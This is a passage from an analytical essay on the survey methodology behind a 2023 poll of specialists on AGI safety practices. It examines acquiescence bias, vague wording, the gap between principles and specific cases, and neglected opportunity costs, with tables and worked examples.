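| Which immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

The ranges cover the three questions on each topic, averaged across countries. The questions about doctors used statements with "usually", and the questions about jobs used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true". Item-specific questions had higher quality in nearly every case. The exception among the averages was a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which had a quality of only 0.21 in the item-specific format. Saris and colleagues suspect that people could not answer it well because they do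 not know what doctors hold back.

Item-specific questions may also produce less agreement. The polling firm YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about whether the British government was doing enough to help Ukraine in its war against Russia. When asked "Do you agree that the government is not doing enough", 22% agreed. When the wording was "agree or disagree", 24% agreed, not a real difference. When respondents could choose between too little, too much and about the right amount, only 17% chose "too little".

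If 17% is the true figure, the agree–disagree results imply that *a* was between 6% and 8%. However, the item-specific question had an easy middle answer, "about the right amount", that the other versions lacked. Part of the difference may come from people who chose that answer because it was available. In a separate experiment, YouGov found much larger effects from leading wording.

### Studies that found less benefit

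*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared item-specific and agree–disagree questions about political efficacy, people's sense that they can understand and influence politics. It used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, a survey of American voters. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, and they were no more valid even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. The results could mean that agree–disagree questions do little harm, or that changing the answer options does not fix the problem.

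*Accentuating the Negative?* reports a 2004 Canadian experiment in which researchers gave a random half of a national panel the usual negatively worded statements about political efficacy and the other half positively worded ones. They found no evidence that the negative wording was a problem. Saris and colleagues acknowledge that earlier comparisons of the two formats had mixed results, and that many did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

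Methodologists on balance still favour item-specific questions. *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, a review of research on both formats, recommends them. But the case for them rests mostly on how well answers distinguish respondents from one another, not on whether the average answer is too high. A question can be low quality in the sense of Saris and colleagues and still give roughly the right average, if respondents' errors cancel out. A question can also put respondents in the right order even though its average is too high.

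The quality results therefore matter mainly for comparing respondents in the 2023 survey. If specialists use an agree–disagree scale differently, a cluster analysis may group them by those habits instead of by their opinions. These differences could also blur the comparison between developers' staff and academics. The five-point gap in Cruz and colleagues' better panel and the drop of five to seven points that YouGov measured are more relevant to the average of 85%.

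### Whether specialists acquiesce

All of these experiments sampled the general public, not specialists answering questions about their own field. Older studies suggest that specialists would acquiesce less. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender roles across Europe, cites several that found more acquiescence among less educated and older people. Cruz and colleagues cite experiments in which the most educated respondents were the least sensitive to wording.

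Their own results are less reassuring. In the better panel, acquiescence was no lower among people with more education, and it did not correlate with scores on a short test of political knowledge. A postgraduate degree may therefore not protect against it. But knowing political facts, such as who leads the US Supreme Court, is different from having spent years working on the subject of the survey, as most of the specialists in the 2023 survey had.

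Of the three explanations, deference seems the least likely to apply, because the respondents included professors and heads of research organisations who had as much standing as the people asking. The survey was also anonymous and had no interviewer, but it is uncertain whether removing the interviewer reduces acquiescence. Studies cited in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* found more acquiescence on the telephone than face to face, while another found no difference between mail, telephone and face-to-face surveys.

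Politeness could matter more, since Schuett and colleagues probably knew many of the people they invited. It's harder to tell a colleague than a stranger that his list of practices is bad, even on an anonymous form. Many respondents may also have sympathised with the effort to write down best practices, and hesitated to give a reasonable-sounding one a low rating.

The survey itself supports low effort more than any other explanation. The median time of eleven minutes works out at 13 seconds a statement for someone who rated all fifty and 22 seconds for someone who rated only the thirty compulsory ones. The true figures must be lower, because respondents also read definitions, answered questions about themselves and could write in missing practices. Some statements had nine or ten words, but the one about publishing the results of internal risk assessments had 39 and included an exception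 and an additional requirement. Fifteen seconds is enough to read that statement but leaves little time to think of a reason to reject it.

Quick answers are weaker evidence of default agreement among specialists than among the public, however. A specialist who has written papers on model audits already has an opinion, so a ten-second answer may be sincere. Default agreement is more likely on practices that few respondents had studied, such as enterprise risk management.

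Respondents could avoid guessing by choosing "I don't know", but this option may not prevent acquiescence. In Cruz and colleagues' better panel, wording had the strongest effect when "not sure" was among the answers.

There is therefore no good reason to assume that specialists are immune to acquiescence, and no evidence that they acquiesce more than attentive members of the public. If *a* was 5%, as in the better panel, true average support for the fifty practices was between 80% and 85%. If it was 10%, as in Krosnick's estimate, support was between 75% and 85%. In both cases, acquiescence would explain only a small part of the high agreement, and the popular practices would still have majority support after correcting for it. The correction would matter more for practices with close to 50% support, where a few points could decide whether a majority supported them.

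### Testing it with a few dozen specialists

The obvious way to measure acquiescence among specialists is a split-sample experiment, which gives half of them the agree–disagree version of each question and the other half an item-specific version. But there are so few specialists that each group would be small. Schuett and colleagues had 51 respondents, which would have left about 25 for each version.

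Suppose that 98% agreed with outside audits in the agree–disagree group and 85% chose the equivalent answer in the item-specific group. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 25 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 25) = 0.077

The margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 15 points, so a 13-point gap is consistent with no difference and with a difference of 28 points. The formula is only approximate for shares so close to 100%, but a more exact one would still leave the comparison inconclusive.

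The experiment would need about 70 specialists per version, or 140 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 98% and 85%. Schuett and colleagues invited only 92. Detecting a five-point difference, such as 90% against 85%, would take about 680 per version, and there may not be that many specialists in the world.

Pooling the answers across statements helps if researchers only want the average effect. Hill and Roberts randomised each question separately, so each respondent saw a mixture of original and reversed statements. With 51 specialists each rating 45 statements, about 1,140 ratings would be of original statements and about as many of reversed ones. If the ratings were independent, the margin of error for the average gap would be about three points. The real margin would be wider because some people acquiesce much more than others, but researchers might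 still be able to distinguish a bias of 10% from none. They could not tell from the pooled answers which practices had lost or gained support.

A within-person design, in which every specialist answers both versions, can compare the versions for a single practice. Only specialists who change their answers count in the comparison. If 50 of 51 specialists agreed with audits on the agree–disagree version and 43 chose the equivalent answer on the item-specific version, at least seven must have switched. If exactly seven switched, the probability of all seven switching in the same direction by luck would be one in 64. The same percentages would then be good evidence of a real difference, although they were almost no evidence of one in a split sample.

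The main weakness of this design is that specialists who remember saying that developers should commission audits will probably try to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least 20 minutes between related questions are necessary to prevent this. The European Social Survey could fill an hour with other topics, but an eleven-minute questionnaire for busy experts is too short to leave that gap. A researcher could instead send the second version a week or two later, but some specialists would not answer twice, and their reasons might be related to their opinions.

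The order of the versions also matters, because people who have just answered a clear item-specific question may use that answer as a guide to the agree–disagree one. Researchers can randomize which version each specialist sees first, then compare only the first answers as a small split-sample experiment.

Researchers would also have to decide, before collecting any data, which item-specific answers count as support. Answering "too few" corresponds naturally to agreeing that developers should commission more outside audits. On a scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important", it's much less clear whether a specialist who chooses "slightly important" would have agreed that developers should commission audits. Counting only "very important" and above as support could make agreement appear to fall sharply, even if no one had changed their mind.

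## Whether vague wording hides disagreement

Better answer options cannot fix a statement that means different things to different people. If researchers asked whether developers impose too few, too many or about the right number of "appropriate" safety restrictions, each specialist would still have her own restrictions in mind. "Adequate", "sufficiently dangerous" and "powerful" are vague in the same way. The objection to the 2023 survey is that respondents interpreted such words to fit whatever they favoured, and were then all counted as supporters of a single practice.

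### Three people who agree about pausing

One of the statements was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." Forty-seven of the 51 respondents agreed with it, 38 of them strongly. Imagine three specialists among the 38:

- Ana would pause once tests show that a model can break into ordinary software without human help.
- Ben expects many models to be able to do that, and thinks developers can manage it by restricting who uses them. He would pause only if a model gave an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.
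- Chloe thinks a developer can deal with any risk of misuse by keeping the model unreleased. She would pause only if the model tried to escape its developer's control.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into ordinary software but does neither of the other things. Ana wants development to stop, while Ben and Chloe want it to continue, even though all three gave the same answer in the survey. Ana will accuse the developer of ignoring a practice that specialists overwhelmingly support if it continues, and Ben and Chloe will think it has wasted months on a manageable problem if it pauses.

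The word "sufficiently" makes the statement hard to disagree with. It is naturally read as "sufficiently dangerous to justify a pause", so the statement says only that developers should pause when they ought to pause. Only someone who thinks no capability could ever justify a pause has a clear reason to disagree. Two respondents did disagree and two more were neutral, so the statement wasn't quite empty. The other 47 answers show that nearly all these specialists think some capabilities would justify a pause, but not how dangerous those capabilities would have to be.

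"Pause the development process" is also open to interpretation. It could mean halting one training run for a week or stopping all work on a line of models until someone solves the problem. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had settled what developers should do when they detect dangerous capabilities, or whether several developers could pause together. Participants in their workshop listed how to define thresholds as one of the open research questions.

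The unspecified threshold also makes a comparison between groups ambiguous. Developers' staff rated pausing lower than other respondents did. They may have been less willing to pause, or they may have pictured a lower threshold and therefore more frequent pauses.

### Counting the open words

The questionnaire defined AGI, AGI labs and safety practices, but not "powerful", which appears in 15 of the fifty statements. Another five contain "appropriate", "sufficiently" or "adequate". A further 14 have different words that leave an amount or a boundary open, such as "closely" monitoring systems, "rigorous" background checks and "critical" decisions. The remaining 16, including those on bug bounties and a chief risk officer, have no obvious word of this kind.

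| Wording of the statement | Number of statements | Average of the mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "appropriate", "sufficiently", "adequate" or "powerful" | 20 | 1.34 |
| Contains only other open words | 14 | 1.42 |
| Contains no obvious open word | 16 | 1.43 |

The first row has the lowest score, but it should have the highest if open words raised agreement across the board. This is a rough check. Sorting the statements takes judgement, since "continually" evaluating a model could count as open or as reasonably clear. The statements also differ in subject, and scores within the first row run from 0.44 to 1.90, a much larger spread than the gaps between rows.

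It also matters which part of a statement is vague. The statement that developers should notify other developers before deploying powerful models doesn't define "powerful", but the duty is definite, so a specialist who doesn't want rivals to receive advance notice can reject it. The statement that developers should take "adequate measures" against espionage leaves the duty itself undefined, so a specialist can read it as requiring only measures she already thinks worthwhile.

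Twelve statements are vague in this way about how much they require: extensive risk assessment, appropriate restrictions, close monitoring, state-of-the-art alignment techniques, continual evaluation, a significant fraction of staff on safety, adequate protection against espionage, rigorous background checks, scrutiny and security in proportion to a model's capabilities, and a gradual approach to both training and release. Their scores average 1.59, against 1.33 for the other 38 statements.

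Respondents also found these twelve statements easier to judge. They chose "I don't know" for six of 572 ratings (1%), compared with 92 of 1,713 (5%) on the rest. Nobody chose it for the statements containing "adequate measures" or "appropriate safety restrictions", although neither names a measure that a developer must take. Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether raising external scrutiny "in proportion to" capabilities would entail larger red teams, a mix of methods or more time. Still, 48 of the 51 respondents agreed with that statement, and one chose "I don't know".

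This pattern weakly supports the objection. The second sorting was done only after the first turned up nothing, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance. The twelve also include risk assessment and monitoring, which specialists may favour on their merits however they are worded. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the subject would take a split-sample experiment, in which some respondents see a loosely worded version of a practice and others see a tightly worded one.

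### A category and its members

The statements on how developers release models come closest to such an experiment, because all 51 respondents rated a general category and three specific policies within or near it.

| Statement | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | All who agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish appropriate safety restrictions | 8 | 42 | 50 | 1.80 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 22 | 25 | 47 | 1.33 |
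| Do not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 14 | 29 | 43 | 1.25 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 16 | 23 | 39 | 1.19 |

The statement on restrictions gave limits on who can use a model, and how, as examples. Staged release and API-only access are both limits of that kind, yet at least 11 of the 50 people who wanted appropriate restrictions did not agree that developers should strongly consider API-only access. As the objection predicts, more people agreed with restrictions in general than with these specific ones. But at least three quarters of respondents supported each specific restriction, and for staged release the change was mostly from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree".

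Schuett and colleagues attribute some of the high overall agreement in their survey to abstract framing. But they suspect that staged release, API access and open-sourcing scored lower because the statements "were too general", since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. If generality can both raise and lower agreement, it can be used to explain any score after the fact.

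The two can be reconciled if "general" means something different in each. The word "appropriate" allows for exceptions, so a specialist who thinks some models need hardly any restrictions can still agree. "Deploy powerful models in stages" allows for none, so a specialist who can think of a model for which stages would be pointless has a reason not to agree. Agreement would then rise when a statement is vague about how much to do and fall when it is strict about when to do it.

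If vague wording hides disagreement, writing an exception into a rule should win over the doubters. The statement on open-sourcing allowed developers to release a model openly if they could demonstrate that this was "sufficiently safe". Seven of 51 respondents still disagreed, and no compulsory statement drew more disagreement. The exception did not hide that some specialists evidently object to putting the burden of proof on the developer.

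Vague wording probably wasn't the main reason that registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" scored only 1.06. Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate, which the survey left open on purpose. But the statement on reporting accidents and near misses also referred to "appropriate state actors", and it scored 1.72. The statement on notifying state actors before a release scored 0.90, and the same 51 respondents rated all three. Only two chose "I don't know" for registration, so what the government would learn, and when, probably mattered more than which state actor was meant.

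Loose phrasing also can't explain the gap between information security standards (1.48) and enterprise risk management (1.00), because the two statements were worded alike. Schuett and colleagues thought the frameworks named in both statements "might have been too specific" and blamed this for the many "I don't know" answers. So a specific statement can lose agreement because respondents don't recognise the details, even if none of them object.

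### Democratic principles and their applications

Long before anyone surveyed AI specialists, political scientists found that people agree more on general principles than on specific cases. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) examined the common claim among political theorists that democracy cannot survive unless citizens agree almost unanimously on its basic principles. They drew random samples of 1% of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers read them five abstract statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and ten statements that applied the principles to particular cases.

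Agreement with the abstract statements ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%, similar to the highest levels in the 2023 survey. None of the ten applications drew 90% agreement or 90% disagreement, and on six of them, answers in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity. In one application, most voters agreed that only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects, although this denies some citizens the equal chance that nearly everyone had just endorsed.

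Prothro and Grigg expected agreement at least among highly educated voters. Those voters gave more democratic answers to every question, but even they reached 90% agreement on only three of the ten applications in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee. On the referendum question, 75.8% of the highly educated in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee took the undemocratic side. Education isn't the same as expertise, but these results cast doubt on the assumption that well-informed people have already worked out what their principles imply.

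Part of the gap could come from acquiescence bias. The democratic answer was to agree with all five abstract statements but to disagree with six of the ten applications. People who agree by default would have made voters look more democratic on the abstract statements and less democratic on the applications. However, Prothro and Grigg worded the applications on speeches against religion and in favour of communism so that agreeing was democratic, and voters in both cities split on those too.

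Prothro and Grigg considered two other objections. The first was that the applications did not follow from the principles. They replied that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, so they should be allowed to vote in the referendum. The second was that people understood the questions differently. Prothro and Grigg conceded that this "undoubtedly influenced the results", and inferred that respondents who would not let a communist speak were reacting against communism, not free speech. But they argued that citizens bring the same reactions to real decisions, and that the answers differed systematically between groups.

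Mentioning a communist in a statement about free speech makes it more precise, but also brings in a consideration that the abstract version left out. A detailed statement about audits would likewise bring in commercial secrets, delay and the competence of governments. Agreement might fall because the abstract statement had hidden a disagreement, or because the detailed one covers more issues.

A later article, *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, credits the 1960 study with bringing some "empirical clarity" to a murky debate. It also points out that the study covered only two small cities. That limits how far the percentages generalise, and Prothro and Grigg themselves called the two communities atypical. The article also argues that the study's bold challenge to theorists distracted readers from its "essentially conservative premises", but this criticism concerns the study's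 politics more than the gap it measured.

The study itself gives a stronger reason not to trust specific questions too much. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a Black citizen should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor there, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. The abstract answers matched this behaviour better than the specific ones. Likewise, if specialists agreed less with a detailed statement on pausing, they might still not oppose a pause when a developer announced one.

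### Reasons built into the question

Wording can also change answers by giving respondents a reason to choose one side. YouGov tested this with the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that some British politicians want to leave. It randomly split survey respondents into three groups. One group judged a statement that the UK should withdraw so that it could better control who enters and leaves the country. Another judged a statement that the UK should remain so that everyone could enjoy strict legal protection of their rights. The third group simply chose between withdrawing and remaining.

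| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree, with a reason for leaving | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Agree or disagree, with a reason for staying | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Neutral choice, no reason given | 20% | 48% | 32% |

Adding a reason for leaving to the question nearly doubled support for leaving, and adding a reason for staying raised support for staying by 13 points. Only the two one-sided versions used an agree–disagree format, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, probably contributed. But that effect was only five to seven points in YouGov's separate experiment on Ukraine. The share who took neither side also fell when the question included a reason, which suggests that some people with no settled opinion adopted the view it contained.

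Most of the 2023 statements gave no reason for the practice, so they were less slanted than YouGov's. But the definitions at the start of the questionnaire introduced a slant by describing safety practices as policies, processes and structures "intended to reduce risk". Respondents therefore read about the benefit of every practice, and about no drawbacks, before rating the first one. A few statements also used loaded terms. Forty-four respondents agreed that developers should avoid releasing models in ways likely to create "hype", and only one disagreed, perhaps because few people will defend something called hype. A statement about "publicity" might have divided them more.

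YouGov's effect would probably not be the same size among specialists. YouGov chose the Convention because it is complicated and most people rarely think about it. Specialists in AI safety already knew that audits are meant to reduce risk, and many would have had counterarguments ready.

### When a general agreement is worth having

Defenders of the survey can reply that the EU's AI Act also began with a general duty and then moved to the details. In 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, its Article 9 required developers of high-risk systems to have a risk management system. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were then writing the detailed standards for that requirement.

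The comparison overlooks who fills in the details. A standards committee has to publish one version, and members who lose the argument can see what they have lost. A survey has no committee, so every reader can supply her own version and claim that the specialists support it. Ana can cite the 47 respondents when she demands a pause, and a developer can cite them when it says that its model isn't dangerous enough to need one. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* similarly concluded that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle".

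Some general agreements are more useful than others, depending on what they rule out. Agreeing that developers should commission outside audits before deployment rules out having no audits, relying on internal checks alone, and auditing only after release. Agreeing that developers should pause for sufficiently dangerous capabilities rules out only a policy of never pausing. General agreement therefore gives a committee something to start from on audits, red teaming and board risk committees, but much less on "appropriate" restrictions or "adequate" protection against spies.

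The statements also gave no date, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. Participants in their workshop named differing views on when AGI will arrive as one obstacle to creating best practices, so respondents could have had dates in mind that were years apart.

### One statement at three levels of detail

Rewriting the statement on audits shows where disagreement could be hiding:

- **General.** Developers should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models.
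- **Intermediate.** Before releasing a model more capable than any it has released so far, a developer should have an outside organisation test it for dangerous capabilities, and should publish a summary of the findings.
- **Detailed.** From next year, before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a developer should give an auditor chosen by a government agency sixty days' access to the model's weights and internal test results, and should not release the model if the auditor objects.

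Fifty of 51 respondents supported the general version. The intermediate version could lose support from people who think auditors should also examine a company's security or governance, and from people who worry that even a summary would help someone misuse the model. It could also gain a few supporters, because it doesn't require developers to audit minor updates.

Specialists could disagree with at least five parts of the detailed version. Some would object that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to danger. Others would not trust a government to choose the auditor, or would worry that handing over the weights makes theft more likely. Some would find sixty days far too long and others too short, and some would object that a veto turns the auditor's advice into a licensing decision. A specialist who wants a stricter rule and one who wants a looser rule might therefore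 both choose "disagree".

Suppose that each of these five details puts off 15% of the people who support audits in general, which means each has the backing of 85%. If the same people object every time, 85% of supporters remain. If different people object to each detail, only 25% remain, because 5 × 15% = 75% have dropped out. If the objections are unrelated to one another, the share that remains is:

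0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44

An audit rule could thus fail to win a majority even though a large majority backs every part of it. The result for the whole package would not show which detail respondents objected to, and a reader could easily mistake it for opposition to audits.

Asking about each detail separately would avoid this. For example, specialists could choose how long an auditor should have with a model before its release: no time, up to two weeks, about a month, or two months or more. If most chose about a month, the general statement would have hidden very little disagreement. If half chose up to two weeks and the other half two months or more, their near-unanimous support for audits would have hidden a real disagreement.

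## Why a question that names no cost draws agreement

A survey could define every term, offer balanced answer options, and still find approval for nearly every practice it lists. If a question asks how long an outside auditor should have with a new model, a specialist who answers "about a month" thinks a month is better than a week. Her answer doesn't show what she would have the developer give up for the extra three weeks.

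The Unjournal's first evaluator asked whether specialists would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases.

All fifty practices are meant to reduce risk. Nearly all of them probably would, if only a little, and the statements mention almost no drawbacks. A specialist therefore has a reason to disagree only if she thinks a practice is useless or harmful, and few specialists think that about red teaming. If this explanation is right, the 85% average means that most specialists consider most of the practices better than nothing. Specialists could agree this often without misreading the statements or trying to be polite.

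An audit that delays a developer can reduce safety as well as profit. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' workshop named incentives to race as one obstacle to best practices, because a developer may fear that a less responsible rival will overtake it if it slows down. If that fear is justified, even a specialist who cares only about safety should count a careful developer's delay as a drawback.

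### Four practices and a budget of eight

The opportunity cost of a choice is what someone must give up to make it. Suppose a developer has eight units of money and staff time to spend on safety and can choose among four practices. Benefits and costs are in the same units.

| Practice | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3.00 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
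| D | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |

Every practice brings more benefit than it costs, so well-informed specialists would agree with all four. If they agreed more strongly with the more beneficial ones, A would get the highest score. But a developer that started with the highest-scoring practice would spend its whole budget on A and get a benefit of 10. It could instead adopt B, C and D for a total cost of 6, get a benefit of 13, and have 2 units of its budget left.

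Telling respondents the cost of A would not prevent this mistake, because 10 is still more than 8. A is a bad purchase only compared with the other three.

The result depends on the budget. With 10 units, the best choice is A and B, for a benefit of 16. With 14 units, the developer can adopt all four practices, and the specialists' unanimous "yes" to each is the right advice. The result also assumes that each practice brings the same benefit whether or not the others are adopted. If C did nothing without A, B, C and D would bring a benefit of only 8, and A would be the best use of the original budget. The example is therefore less relevant if practices work only in combination, as the portfolio argument assumes.

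People often overlook opportunity costs even when the choice is simple. *Opportunity cost neglect*, a meta-analysis of experiments, describes a 2009 study in which researchers asked people whether they would buy consumer products. Reminding them that they could spend the money on something else reduced the share willing to buy from 73% to 37%.

People may be especially likely to overlook costs when the subject is safety. Gustav Tinghög, who studies how people set priorities in health care, argues in *The psychology of opportunity costs* that patient safety often seems to override every other consideration, and that decision-makers rarely discuss other uses of the resources when the aim is to reduce a risk. The costs of regulation are even easier to overlook, because most of them fall on companies and never appear in a government's budget. The law article *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* argues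 that voters who ignore opportunity costs demand policies they would otherwise oppose, in regulation as well as public spending.

### More services and lower taxes

Opinion researchers met a similar problem in the 1970s, when many Americans wanted more from government and also wanted to pay less for it. In 1978, California's voters passed Proposition 13, which capped property taxes and forced substantial cuts in local budgets. The political scientists David Sears and Jack Citrin studied this tax revolt and found that Californians wanted lower taxes and smaller government, but also the same or better services.

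People may ask for more services and lower taxes because they don't connect the two sides of the budget, or because they think the government wastes their money. Someone who believes that a fifth of all tax revenue is wasted can ask for 10% more services and 10% lower taxes without contradicting herself. If the government collects $100, she thinks $80 of it pays for useful services. Raising that to $88 would still fit within the $90 collected after the tax cut. Ladd, Potter and colleagues (1979), in *The Polls*, reviewed polls from the time of the tax revolt and found widespread dissatisfaction among Americans, both with how much they paid in taxes and with how the government spent the money.

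Susan Welch's *The "More for Less" Paradox* (1985) tested whether people who wanted more public spending had a way of paying for it in mind other than taxes. It used a survey of more than 900 randomly chosen households in a midwestern state, carried out between February and April 1983. Respondents wanted more spending on a wide range of services and also wanted lower taxes. They saw no contradiction, because they thought the government could pay for the services by moving money between programmes or raising it in other ways, such as charging users.

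Welch found "moderate support" for this explanation and concluded that the wish for a free lunch was less widespread than it looked. So part of the paradox reflected a consistent view. But reallocation may not free up enough money, and people who want it may disagree about what to cut. For example, two neighbours could both ask for better schools, one expecting the money to come from roads and the other from welfare. They would give the same answer to a question about schools alone.

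Naming an alternative can change people's answers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Put it on my, er, his tab*, an article about American attitudes to taxes, describes polls in 2001 in which people preferred, by at least two to one, using a budget surplus for Medicare and Social Security over cutting income taxes, although other polls showed broad support for tax cuts.

The specialists in the 2023 survey might have had a similarly consistent view. Nearly all of them wanted a significant fraction of a developer's employees to work on safety. If they assumed that developers would fund all fifty practices by spending less on capabilities, they could support every practice without contradiction. A developer would still have to decide which practices to fund first, and a specialist who expects a large shift in spending may have a different list of practices in mind from one who expects a small shift.

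The problem is worse with the specialists than with taxpayers. Taxpayers know that they will have to pay for at least some of what they ask for. Most of the specialists would not pay for the practices they endorsed, so they had less reason to think about the cost.

### Traces of cost in the 2023 answers

If specialists did think about costs, those whose employers would bear them should have been less enthusiastic about the more burdensome practices. Developers' staff gave lower scores to pausing training and to dealing with governments, which fits this prediction. The table lists academics and civil society separately for these and two other practices that would limit a developer's freedom or expose its plans.

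| Practice | Developers' staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding capabilities jumps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Letting other developers' researchers scrutinise a model | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

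Pausing is the clearest case. The scores of the 22 academics and civil society respondents add up to 42 out of a possible 44, and those of the four people who belonged to none of the three groups add up to 6 out of 8. A single "somewhat disagree" would have made either total impossible, so both of the people who disagreed with pausing must have worked for developers. Still, more than 20 of the 25 developer staff agreed.

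None of these gaps was statistically significant. On a rough comparison of the means, a gap as large as the one on pausing would come up by chance about one time in fifty, which would count as significant if pausing were the only practice in the survey. But with fifty practices, two or three gaps are likely to look significant by chance. Schuett and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with fifty tests the most striking gap needs a p-value below 0.1%.

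The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. Staff supported avoiding capabilities jumps more than outsiders did, even though this would mean holding back the most valuable products a developer could make. Staff also supported scrutiny by rivals more than outsiders did. Only 18 staff and 12 outsiders gave a scored answer to either statement, so these gaps are no more reliable than the others.

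Even a real gap would not show that cost was the reason, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. Notifying a government takes very little money or staff time. Staff may have disliked it because it would reveal plans or invite interference, which are also costs, or because they doubted that officials would do anything useful with the information.

Another way to check whether specialists weighed costs is to compare practices. If they subtracted a practice's cost from its benefit, they should have agreed more with the less costly of two equally beneficial practices.

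| Practice | Main burden on the developer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive risk assessment before deployment | Staff time before every release | 1.90 |
| A significant fraction of staff on safety | A large part of the payroll | 1.69 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | Idle computers and later releases | 1.61 |
| Military-grade information security | Equipment, staff and slower work | 1.40 |
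| Avoiding hype | Less publicity | 1.18 |
| Registering large training runs | Paperwork | 1.06 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | A message | 0.90 |
| Notifying other developers before deployment | A message | 0.44 |

The four practices that would take the most money or time all scored higher than the four that would take the least. The overall contrast is weaker than these eight suggest, because some other practices that take little money or time also scored well. A plan for responding to security incidents, for example, scored 1.74. The pattern is still easier to explain if respondents mostly rated how much good a practice would do, but the scores would look the same if they had also considered the costs and found them small beside the benefits.

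### An expensive policy that most officials rejected

Surveys without stated costs sometimes produce clear opposition. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz and colleagues (2025) asked American officials in 2022 and 2023 whether each of fifteen AI policies would be beneficial. They write in their summary that majorities supported most of the policies, though the text of their results names only six with majority support. 58% opposed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

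Universal basic income is well known for being expensive, so respondents could supply the price themselves, and many of them decided against the policy. This looks like evidence for the argument that questions draw agreement when they name no cost. The respondents were 1,028 local elected officials rather than members of the public, and they were used to thinking about money, since such officials commonly vote on budgets.

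But 76% of the officials supported retraining workers, which also costs a great deal. In American politics, retraining sounds like help finding work, while universal basic income sounds like welfare with no duty to work, which Republicans tend to oppose on principle. Republicans made up 57% of the sample, and the partisan gap was wider on universal basic income than on any other policy in the survey.

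Ideology therefore explains the result at least as well as cost does, and it also explains why retraining drew so much support, which cost alone can't. The two explanations overlap, because dislike of taxes and large public programmes is part of the ideology. To separate them, researchers would have to describe the same basic income at randomly assigned prices and check whether support among Republicans and Democrats fell as the price rose.

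A respondent needs some reason to say no, and many Americans already had one for universal basic income. Most of the practices in the 2023 survey were not controversial in this way. Restrictions on open-sourcing were an exception, because open release has vocal defenders.

### Whether the specialists had already counted the cost

Defenders of the 2023 survey can point out that "should" usually means "should, all things considered". A friend who says you should see a doctor has normally considered that it will take up a morning. Likewise, specialists who agreed that developers should commission audits may have decided that audits were worth the delay.

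The least popular practice, notifying other developers, would cost almost nothing, which gives this reading some support. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought it unrealistic. They add that it may be more feasible than people expect, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, probably not by coincidence. If they are right about the respondents, at least some were considering practical obstacles as well as benefits.

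But considering everything about one practice doesn't show how it compares with another. In the example above, A, B, C and D are each worth their cost, so a specialist who had weighed everything about each one would be right to say that the developer should adopt it. A developer with a budget of 8 still couldn't tell from her four answers that it should leave out A.

"AGI labs should" also leaves unclear whether all developers would act or only one. A developer that delays its releases for an audit loses ground to its rivals unless they have to delay too. Workshop participants pointed out that developers might give up profit for safety only if the others did too. So a specialist could want all developers to commission long audits but not want any one of them to do so alone.

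Defenders can also argue that specialists know what these practices cost. Some respondents clearly had costs in mind, since several of the practices they added to the list were about balancing profit against the benefit to society, such as protecting a developer from lawsuits over profits it had given up. But people who know about a cost may not think about it during a quick questionnaire. *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (Persson and Tinghög, 2020) reports experiments with 957 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants who played the role of policy makers were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when the experiment drew attention to opportunity costs. Experts were only part of the sample, so this result doesn't prove that experts overlook costs too, but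 it gives no reason to assume that they don't.

If an effect of that size carried over to the 2023 survey, the most popular practices would still have broad support. Support for outside audits would fall from 98% to about 90%. But support for avoiding capabilities jumps would fall from 57% to about 50%, so it might no longer have a majority. The effect could be much larger for a practice that delayed a release for months.

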